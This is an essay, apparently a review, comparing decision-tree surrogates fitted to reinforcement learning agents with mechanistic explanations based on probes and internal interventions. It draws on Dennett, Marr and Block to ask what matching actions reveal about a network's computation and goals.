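# Behavioral surrogates versus mechanistic explanations of reinforcement learning agents

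## Surrogates, networks and the claims made about them

A behavioral surrogate of a reinforcement learning agent is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short program, that researchers fit to the actions of a trained neural network so that it chooses nearly the same ones. A mechanistic explanation of the same agent describes the internal variables and steps by which the network produces its actions, and researchers test it by changing those variables and steps. Surrogates are appealing partly because a person can read a small tree but not a network with millions of weights. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from reading a surrogate about the network: what internal features it has, whether it plans, how it will act in untested situations, and what it is pursuing.

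### Agents, policies and visited states

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding it for the results. The agent observes its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and observes again. In LunarLander, a standard test, the agent must land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The spacecraft's state is a short list of numbers (position, velocity, angle, whether each leg touches the ground), and at each step the agent fires one of three engines or none. One attempt, from release to landing or crash, is an episode. The total reward over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the agent to increase its expected return.

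An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from its observations and any memory it keeps. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network implements the policy. Many such networks also estimate action values. An action's value is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

The policy also determines which states the agent visits. A competent lander spends nearly all its time upright and slowing down, and almost none upside down at high speed. Recordings of that agent therefore cover only a small fraction of the physically possible states, and a surrogate fitted to them has the same limited coverage.

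### Distilling a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one input with a cutoff, and the answer selects the next test, until the path ends in an action. In one tree from *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), fitted to an agent for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a path leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The features are 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the screen, so a person can follow the path without knowing what any of the tests measures. In LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities, so a person can read the tests as statements about speed or tilt.

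*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a controller's action in one state, from global ones, which summarize the whole policy. A decision tree provides a local explanation through a single path and a global one through all its paths, though there can be many of them. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at a depth of 15 tests, and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

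Distillation means fitting a surrogate to the recorded decisions of a trained network. For a tree, the full procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network in its environment for many episodes.
2. Record every state it visits and the action it takes there.
3. Fit a tree to these pairs, with the states as inputs and the actions as labels.
4. Run the tree in the network's place and record the states that the tree visits.
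5. Feed those states to the network and record the action it would have taken in each.
6. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and go back to step 4.

After a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the tree that did best in validation.

Steps 4 to 6 are included because a tree makes mistakes that take it to states the network never visited. A lander that tilts a little too far soon spins, and a tree fitted only to smooth descents has no data on spins. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states its expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, that bound is 100, so a 1 percent error rate on the expert's recordings does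 not rule out a mistake at every step. If the imitator has the same error rate in the states it visits itself, the expected number of mistakes is only $T\epsilon$, which here is one. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), aims for the smaller number by collecting data in the states the imitator visits. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioral cloning, which is imitation from a fixed set of recordings, with an interactive loop added.

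The loop requires a network that researchers can query at will. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, consider this requirement the loop's main drawback, and their own method works from a fixed set of recordings. Qian and colleagues also stop after step 3, running each network for 1,000 episodes and fitting the surrogate once.

A well-known refinement, VIPER, makes some states count for more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compute for each state the gap between the return that the network's policy can expect from there, $V(s)$, and the value of the worst available action:

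$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the recorded state-action pairs in proportion to the gap in expected outcome between the best and worst actions. States where one wrong move loses the game therefore appear many times in the data, while those where every action leads to much the same result nearly drop out. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played Pong perfectly when given a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels.

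Bastani and colleagues wanted trees for verification because a solver can check a tree's tests far more easily than it can check a network. After the solver found a case in which their tree lost a toy version of Pong, they lengthened the paddle slightly and proved that the tree never loses with the longer paddle. That proof is enough for someone who plans to replace the network with the tree, but it applies to the network only insofar as the two act alike.

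### Equal actions and equal reward

The standard measure of acting alike is action agreement, the share of tested states in which surrogate and network choose the same action. Much of the literature calls it fidelity. For a set $S$ of tested states, a network $\pi$ and a surrogate $\hat{\pi}$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The figure means little until one knows what is in $S$. The multi-agent verification paper fits each tree to 100,000 state-action pairs and measures agreement on 20,000 others, which guards against a tree that has merely memorized its data. Holding states back in this way does not add states of a new kind, however. The network matters as well. One of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same single action throughout its recorded episodes, so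 every surrogate matched it trivially.

High agreement does not guarantee equal reward. On LunarLander, Qian and colleagues distilled one network into several surrogates. The decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0 percent of states but earned only 45.6 percent of its return. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed in 73.0 percent of states but earned 198.4 percent of the network's return, so it cannot have been flying the same way. An earlier study of Atari games, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), reported one surrogate that played badly despite 82.9 percent agreement and another that outscored its network with 54.7 percent agreement.

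Bastani and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be extreme. They construct an environment with episodes of $T$ steps in which the original policy earns $T$. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the original in a share of steps proportional to $1/T$, but it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in a constant share of steps and earns $T - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Counting disagreements gives every state equal weight, although disagreeing loses little reward in most states and a great deal in a few. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where it hardly matters at most moments whether the agent buys, and most of the profit comes from a few large price moves.

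Equal reward also doesn't guarantee equal actions, since a task often has more than one good solution. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) lists average rewards for distilled trees and their networks. They are equal on a swimming task (355 each), but the tree scores far lower on a running task (5,023 against 8,898) and higher on LunarLander (233 against 149). Whether return or agreement should come first depends on the tree's purpose. Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic, which makes sense if the tree is meant to replace the network. If it is meant to explain the network, a higher return is a warning sign that the two act differently. Dispoto and colleagues train their surrogates for both return and agreement.

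### Probes and internal interventions

Everything so far uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a mechanistic analysis must study the network's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. The internals are the weights, which are set during training, and the activations, the numbers each layer computes as the network processes an input.

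A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose someone wants to know whether a lander network encodes that the craft is drifting left. They run the network through a few thousand states, save the activations $z$ of one layer, and label each state with the true direction of drift. Then they fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w^\top z + b$ is positive for leftward drift and negative otherwise. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a linear probe like this on $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot policy that takes in a camera image, readings of the robot's own body and a written instruction.

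If the probe does well on fresh states, that layer contains information about drift, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A sufficiently flexible probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself, whatever the layer contains. The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

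Finding out what the network uses takes an internal intervention: changing its activations or weights and observing how its actions change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the logic: if an internal feature really is a cause of behavior, then changing it should change behavior in a predictable way. The drift probe suggests two such changes. One is to erase the information by removing the part of the activations that lies along $w$,

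$$\tilde{z} = z - \frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and to let the remaining layers run on the result. If the lander stops correcting for drift and otherwise flies as before, the network was probably using what the probe found. (This is amnesic probing.) The other is activation patching. The experimenter copies that same part of the activations from a state with leftward drift into the network while it processes a state with none. If the network now fires the engine that would counter a leftward drift, the copied part carries drift information that the network acts on.

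A null result, in which erasing information doesn't change the agent's behavior, is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues note that the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the action by another route. Erasure can also damage neighboring information, so a change in behavior may come from that damage rather than from losing the targeted information.

An environment intervention changes the situation, for instance by moving the landing pad, and leaves the network unchanged. An experimenter can do this without access to the network's internals, and can apply the same intervention to a network and to its surrogate.

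### Five claims and three positions

When researchers present a distilled tree as an explanation, they may be claiming any of five things about the network, and each requires different evidence:

1. What the agent does in familiar states. In a fast, upright descent it fires the main engine.
2. Which inputs its action depends on. It fires because of its speed, and its height makes no difference.
3. What it will do in new states. Released at high speed just above the ground, it will still fire.
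4. How it computes the action. It might react to a threshold on speed, or it might plan, which means forming possible future action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences.
5. What it is pursuing. It is trying to reach the pad.

Action agreement directly tests the claim about familiar states, but it bears on the other claims only with further argument. Suppose the craft is always fast when high and slow when low in the recorded descents. A tree that tests height can then match a network that responds to speed, and the error about which input matters won't show until someone starts the craft low and fast. Claims about goals have the same problem. The pad in LunarLander is always at the center of the screen, so an agent that seeks the pad lands in the same spot as one that seeks the center.

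In practice, papers tend to blur claims about the surrogate with claims about the network. The multi-agent verification paper counts how often its trees split on each input (distance to the nearest target accounts for 18 percent of splits) and calls the result an audit trail for the controller's behavior. This treats the inputs the tree uses as evidence of which inputs the network uses. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, go further. They distill an agent into a tree, extract the path that the tree follows in a given state, and have a language model turn the path into an explanation in plain English. They say the path indicates which features the agent considers important, approximates its rationale, and can be used to "infer possible intent", although they acknowledge that a tree does not explicitly model causality. For example,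 if the path for an engineer in a simulated search-and-rescue mission tests only for unexplored rooms while rubble is in plain view, they infer that the engineer is currently interested in exploring. They could score such inferences because the agents in their annotated datasets followed hand-written rules that showed what each agent intended, but a trained network has no such rules to check against.

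Researchers hold three positions on how far a surrogate supports these claims. The first is that a sufficiently accurate surrogate explains the agent, so its rules can serve as an account of why the network acts as it does. The second is that matching the agent's actions does not establish how the network computes them. Barez and colleagues argue that two models with identical input-output behavior may work in radically different ways, one using features that generalize and the other using shortcuts, which are cues that happened to accompany the right features during training. The third position accepts this objection and holds that mechanistic explanations are also underdetermined, meaning that two or more different accounts of a network's internals can fit the same evidence equally well, including evidence from interventions.

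## The case that an accurate surrogate explains the agent

The argument that an accurate surrogate explains the agent is based on how well the surrogate predicts the agent's actions. A network that plays an Atari game receives thousands of pixels and could in principle respond to any pattern in them. Suppose a decision tree that tests only the positions and speeds of a few objects picks the same action as the network 95% of the time, in episodes not used to fit the tree. It would be a strange coincidence if those positions and speeds had nothing to do with how the network chooses its actions. People can also use the tree to answer the questions they usually have about an agent, such as why it moved left and what would have made it move right. An explanation in terms of weights and activations would hardly predict the network's actions better, and few people could use it.

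The philosopher Daniel Dennett provides a further argument that applies to goals. On his view, to have a goal is to be reliably predictable as a system that has it, so there is no additional inner fact that a good prediction could leave out.

### Describing Atari agents by their sprites

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) gave an early explicit statement of the argument from prediction in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*. They treat the surrogate "as a proxy for directly explaining the agent", on the intuition that a strong enough surrogate will capture the agent's decision-making. Their agents were Rainbow networks, which learn action values from the screen and combine several improvements to the deep Q-network, an earlier Atari-playing system. They trained a separate agent on each of 13 games for a million steps.

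A tree that tests single pixels would be unreadable, so a program first converts each frame into sprites, the graphical objects of the game. It takes the most common color as background and groups adjacent pixels of the same color. It then records each group's position and calculates its velocity from the change in position since the previous frame. The tree takes these positions and velocities as inputs.

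They also prove that the conversion loses no information, because each frame corresponds to exactly one set of sprites. Some rule over sprites, perhaps a hugely complicated one, will therefore reproduce the network's behavior however the network works inside, so the existence of such a rule is no evidence about the network. The evidence is that an ordinary decision tree is enough. That tree could still be large, because they used the default settings of a standard software library, which don't limit a tree's depth.

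For each game they recorded 25 episodes, in which the agent waited between 0 and 24 steps before acting. They fitted trees to four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. The trees agreed with the network in 74.1 percent of states in Boxing and 98.7 percent in Kung Fu Master, with the other games in between. Boxing breaks the sprite method's assumptions because the boxers' moving arms keep producing new shapes. They then tested the trees on five new episodes, in which the agent waited 25 to 29 steps. Agreement ranged from 58.0 percent in Boxing to 99.9 percent in Kung Fu Master, and in eight games it was higher than on the held-out fifth.

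Sieusahai and Guzdial conclude that the trees have learned a good general model of the agents' behavior. But the Atari emulator adds no randomness, so an agent that waits 26 steps instead of 24 may soon be playing much the same game. Their results with "sticky actions" support this suspicion. In that condition, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one a quarter of the time, which makes episodes more varied. Agreement on new episodes was then 65.3 percent in Space Invaders, compared with 99.5 percent without the randomness, and 66.9 percent in Asterix, compared with 95.7 percent. Some trees still agreed closely with their agents, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where agreement was 98.5 percent.

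### The feature-swap test

Sieusahai and Guzdial recognized that a surrogate might get the right answer for the wrong reason. They could not directly compare a tree's tests with a network's weights, so they reasoned that if the tree's important features are also important to the network, changing them should change what the network does.

For this test they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees, whose outputs combine into one prediction. They took 200 recorded states per game and ranked the sprites in each by Shapley value, which measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. They then made 800 altered versions of each state by overwriting the features of the top 10 percent of sprites with values from other recorded states, and kept the version that most reduced the ensemble's support for its original prediction.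 They showed the altered state to the network only after this selection.

The network changed its action in 72 percent of cases on average, ranging from 40.6 percent in Asterix to 94.6 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. Sieusahai and Guzdial take this to imply "a strong average alignment in decision making" between the surrogate and the agent.

| Game | Agreement, first test (%) | Agreement, new episodes (%) | New episodes, sticky actions (%) | Network changed action after swap (%) |
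|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

The test is of the right kind because it changes what the agent faces and checks whether the network and surrogate respond together. But the result is hard to interpret because Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how often the network would change its action if sprites were swapped at random. Networks often assign nearly equal values to several actions, so a small disturbance can change the choice, and a swap may also produce a screen that could never occur in the game. The figures for Boxing and Asterix add to the doubt, because Boxing had the least accurate surrogate and one of the highest rates of changed actions,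 while Asterix had an accurate surrogate and the lowest rate. Sieusahai and Guzdial interpret the high rates in difficult games as a sign that the surrogate still finds the important features there, but the rates could equally be a sign that almost any large swap changes the action.

The test also counts any change in action as a success. If the surrogate switches from "left" to "right" and the network switches from "left" to "fire", the test records a match even though the two responded differently. The test also used the ensemble rather than the single tree that people would read. Sieusahai and Guzdial do not expect this to matter, since a single tree did about as well as the ensemble on the agreement tests. But that assumes that models that agree on actions also rely on the same features, which the swap test was supposed to check.

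The final check compares the surrogates with human intuition. The top three levels of the Breakout tree all concern the paddle, and one pattern is to keep moving left when already moving left. This pattern predicts well, but the paddle's velocity mostly reflects the agent's own last action, so it explains little about why the agent began to move. Intuition is also unreliable, since some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

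### What later papers claim

Later papers draw conclusions of very different strength from similar evidence. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), among the bolder ones, describes distillation as turning a "black-box" controller into a transparent, human-readable format. Its tree is at most seven tests deep, partly because the researchers gave it a hand-designed feature that combines the current error with its rate of change, as a classical engineering controller does. One test on this feature can replace many. The tree's success shows that this is a compact way to describe the controller's actions, but not that the network computes anything similar.

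Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, which describes an earlier version of the method for turning a tree's path into plain English. They write that the path holds rules the agent "may have reasoned with", and say "may" because the tree only approximates the agent's reasoning. Their prompt to the language model omits this caveat and presents the path as the features the agent chose to look at. In one example, a user asks why a medic in a rescue simulation did not consider a victim in another room. Because the path contains no test for the victim, the model answers that saving the victim was not among the medic's criteria and suggests that the medic's algorithm may be flawed. But the tree may have left out the victim feature only because another feature correlated with it, as height did with speed in the lander's descents.

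In a study with 32 participants, people found these explanations more helpful than template-based ones and did not prefer human-written explanations to them. But a helpful explanation may not be true of the agent. Sieusahai and Guzdial cite earlier work in which even inaccurate explanations increased users' trust, and they warn against using their own method in complex domains before researchers have studied its effects on people.

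*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a surrogate tree for only part of an explanation. It extends a method by Madumal and colleagues that describes how each action affects the environment. This can show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. The newer method therefore takes the reasons for the choice from a tree fitted to the agent's recorded actions. The tree predicted 97.4 percent of actions in the strategy game StarCraft II, but only 72.8 percent in LunarLander and 68.0 percent on a walking task.

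A finished explanation for StarCraft II is roughly that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 units, and that training them will enable an attack, which serves the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The number 18 comes from the tree, and a second model predicts the attack. The goal comes from the reward variables in a causal diagram of the game. The method would therefore give the same goal for an agent that had learned to pursue something else.

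In the accompanying study of 90 participants, the new explanations had a significant advantage over the older causal explanations in only one of three scenarios. Participants in that scenario answered 81 percent of questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for the older explanations, but they had to say what they themselves should do next to help the agent. In the other two scenarios, they had to predict what the agent would do. There the new explanations did better than no explanation, but their advantage over the older ones was not significant.

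By 2026 some authors had given up the claim that a surrogate shows an agent's internal reasoning. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) fit causal graphs to an agent's recorded episodes. They call the graphs surrogates of the policy's behavior and say they do not mean to recover "the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". Their model predicted the agent's action in 88.7 percent of LunarLander test cases, compared with 85.1 percent for a decision tree. Even as an account of behavior, such a graph can include rules of the environment. In one for a small strategy game, an arrow runs from the number of barracks to the number of light units because barracks produce light units, which would be true for any agent that builds barracks.

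In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that a surrogate can reveal something new about a network. They distilled controllers into rules that each apply a simple formula in one region of the state space. On Mountain Car, where a car must gain momentum to climb out of a valley, two rules did as well as the network. They then took rules from one region, mirrored them into the opposite region, and let them override the network there. On a swimming task this raised the return 61 percent of the time, by 4.2 percent at best, while on a reaching task it never helped. When the override raises the return, it shows that the network handles one situation worse than its mirror image. The surrogate led the researchers to a fact about the network's behavior that they could confirm on the network itself, without knowing how the network computes its actions.

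A surrogate can also agree closely with an agent without explaining its actions. The trees that Qian and colleagues fitted to their single-action Ms. Pac-Man agent and to an agent in the game RoadRunner each consist of a single leaf. They prompt a language model to explain a decision by tracing its path through the tree, but the paths in these trees contain no tests, so a perfectly accurate surrogate gives no reason for the action.

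### Dennett's argument about goals

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works out the result from the system's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes the system works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can use the intentional stance to predict that the computer will not take a knight if it would later lose a rook as a result.

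Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires. Attributing a goal must also predict something that was not already obvious. This requirement is his reply to the objection that the strategy seems to work on anything, even a lectern, which stays where it is just as one would expect if it wanted to be there. Attributing that desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew it would stay put.

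The philosopher Robert Nozick raises another objection by imagining Martians who can predict all human behavior from physics alone. If they don't need to ascribe beliefs to people, beliefs may seem to exist only for observers with limited abilities. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and words, all with the same effect on the market, and predicting every particle does not show what these actions have in common. A defender of surrogates can similarly argue that many networks with different weights can act in the same way, so someone who studies the weights of only one may miss the pattern they share.

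Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if the description has to mention exceptions. Suppose a surrogate tree with 50 tests correctly predicts 95 percent of 10,000 recorded LunarLander actions. There are four possible actions, so a plain list needs 2 bits for each, or 20,000 bits. Each test in the tree needs 3 bits to name one of the eight inputs and might need 16 for a cutoff, so the tests take 950 bits. The 51 leaves take another 102, at 2 bits each. Each of the 500 exceptions needs 14 bits for its place in the list and 2 for the correct action, which adds 8,000 bits. For someone who already has the states, the tree and its exceptions take about 9,050 bits, less than half the length of the list. By Dennett's standard, the tree describes a real pattern in the agent's actions.

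That result is about actions, and Dennett separates it from any claim about the inside of the system. He distinguishes the empirical claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behavior from the further empirical claim that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thinks some version of the second claim will probably prove correct for people, but says that one can doubt it without doubting the first. His argument therefore does not support reading a tree's tests as steps in the network's computation.

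A tree can predict an agent's actions successfully without ascribing a goal to it, because the tree uses only the agent's inputs. The intentional stance predicts actions from what the system is assumed to want, so applying Dennett's argument requires stating a goal and showing that it predicts the agent's actions. Simple systems can also be interpreted in many ways. Dennett points out that the same thermostat mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so its internal states are hardly about temperature in particular. More senses and more varied behavior rule out more of the alternatives, but an agent that plays a single Atari game is much closer to the thermostat than to a person.

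### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's criterion with a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves in one of those directions. They express the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese as a utility function $U$, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

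A goal alone does not fix how often the mouse will choose correctly, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible for the goal. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other respects, so that the model assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and its competence. For a single decision $a$ in state $s$, these policies have the form

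$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]\big)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably. The measure then compares the best of these models with a random guess. For a policy $\pi$ with a set of available actions $A$,

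$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. (When there are several decisions, the expected utility in the first formula gives way to a value that includes later steps.)

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model has $\beta = \log 2$ and gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess scores $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and avoidance is just as predictable.

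The measure has several desirable properties. Multiplying all utilities by the same nonzero number leaves the score unchanged. A policy that acts at random scores zero. Any policy also scores zero with respect to an outcome that its actions cannot affect, so the lectern scores zero. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the policy.

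Two experiments tested this in CliffWorld, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. Each scored how well a goal predicted the agent's actions. In the first, the score fell toward zero as the agent's actions became more random. The second tested optimal policies as the goal region grew from one square to as many as four along each of two edges of the grid. The score for the actual reward fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its actions better than the reward function it was optimal for.

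This result favors a behavioral approach to goals, because the approach can identify a more specific target than the one the designers rewarded. The score depends only on which actions the policy takes in the states it visits, so a surrogate that matches the network in all of those states gets the same score for every goal. On this measure the two are equally goal-directed, even if one is a table of reflexes and the other plans. Orseau and colleagues developed Dennett's idea differently in 2018. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), their method calculates the probability that a system is well described as an "agent" rather than a "device". Under this method, a good tree and the goal are rival descriptions of the same behavior.

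*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or internal states. Dennett would accept that the observer chooses the stance, but insists that how well the stance predicts is an objective fact.

The harder problem for MEG is that this fact depends on which variables and situations someone chose to examine. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if one allows utility functions over actions. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the first state and so end up in different parts of the environment. A false goal can also predict behavior well for as long as it correlates with the true one, which limits any inference from behavior to goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest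 that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables its goal concerns, and that this finding would still hold when the situation changes, though in 2024 they considered behavioral methods more practical.

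## The case that matching actions leaves the computation open

Two systems can give the same response to every input and still compute it differently. For this reason, critics of surrogates object to reading a decision tree's tests as steps that the network takes, though they accept that a good tree predicts what the network will do in the kinds of states researchers tested.

The usual vocabulary for this objection comes from research on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguishes three levels for understanding a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because addition satisfies the rules people expect a bill to follow, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it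 adds. It might store numbers in decimal form and add from the rightmost digit, carrying whenever a sum exceeds 9. The level of implementation covers the gears or transistors. Marr holds that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that several algorithms can often carry out the same process even when the numbers are represented in the same way.

A surrogate tree is an algorithm for turning inputs into actions, but it can match a network's actions even if the network uses a different algorithm.

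But Marr thought that behavior can provide evidence about algorithms. He observed that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio rejected their first account of how the brain combines the images from the two eyes mainly because of experiments on human perception. On this view, a surrogate that reproduces a network's mistakes in unusual conditions is better evidence about the network's algorithm than one that reproduces its successes in ordinary conditions.

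### Two programs on a ring

An agent moves around a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at cell 0. It can step up (from 5 it goes to 0) or down (from 0 it goes to 5), and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Program A uses a table that lists "down" for cells 1 and 2 and "up" for cells 3, 4 and 5. Program B reads the goal's position, counts the steps to it in each direction and takes the shorter way, stepping up if they tie. With the goal at 0, the two programs choose the same action in every cell.

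| Cell | Steps to cell 0, down / up | A and B, goal at 0 | A, goal at 3 | B, goal at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at goal | at goal | no entry | up |
| 1 | 1 / 5 | down | down | up |
| 2 | 2 / 4 | down | down | up |
| 3 | 3 / 3 | up | at goal | at goal |
| 4 | 4 / 2 | up | up | down |
| 5 | 5 / 1 | up | up | down |

An internal intervention distinguishes A from B. In cell 2, B has counted 2 steps down and 4 steps up. Overwriting the 2 with a 5 makes B step up instead of down. A has no count to overwrite, and changing its entry for cell 2 affects only that cell. By contrast, a fault that adds 5 to all of B's downward counts reverses its action in both cell 1 and cell 2.

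Changing the environment also distinguishes A from B. If the goal moves to cell 3, B still takes a shortest route, while A steps the wrong way from cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 and always ends up at cell 0.

Suppose a researcher records B with the goal always at 0 and fits a decision tree. The tree needs only one test, which gives a step down if the cell number is at most 2 and a step up otherwise. It agrees with B in every state, and recordings of A would give the same tree. Because the goal never moved in either set of recordings, no fitting method could reveal from them that B responds to the goal's position.

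Moving the goal still does not show whether a program counts steps. A larger table, with one entry for each of the 30 combinations of cell and goal, would match B wherever the goal went, yet it would not count steps. A program that counts the steps to cell 0 without reading the goal's position would fail as A does when the goal moves, even though changing its count would change its action. Moving the goal therefore shows whether a program's actions depend on the goal's position, while changing an internal variable shows whether the program uses that variable. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from moves alone whether a network that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is planning.

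### A table that can hold a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that passes for a person by looking up its replies in a huge table. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team could in principle fill the table with every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. After each remark, the machine finds the conversations in the table that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it.

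Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as one branching tree, with a sensible reply prepared for each thing the other person might say. He concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" in both versions, because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their mental processes were quite different from ours, but he argues that some ways of producing a sensible reply involve no intelligence, so behavior alone cannot show whether a machine is intelligent.

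A distilled tree resembles this machine in one respect. When the tree lands a spacecraft, it relies partly on a record of work that the network did earlier, and that record need not preserve how the network did it.

The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block discusses an estimate that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular trained network computes, because a real network has limited storage. On a ring of 1,000 cells, a full table needs 999,000 entries, one for each pair of current cell and different goal cell, while the counting program is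 the same length for a ring of any size. If a network with far fewer than 999,000 weights chose correctly for pairs that were not in its training data, its behavior and size together would be good evidence against a plain table.

That argument relies on the network's size, which is a fact about its inside. Block makes a similar point about opponents who redefine intelligence as responding sensibly without an explosion of stored or searched possibilities. They have added a condition on internal processing, which is what he was arguing for. Ruling out a table also leaves many other algorithms possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his reasoning and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than of its internal processes, counts against its intelligence.

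### Every ReLU network is also a tree

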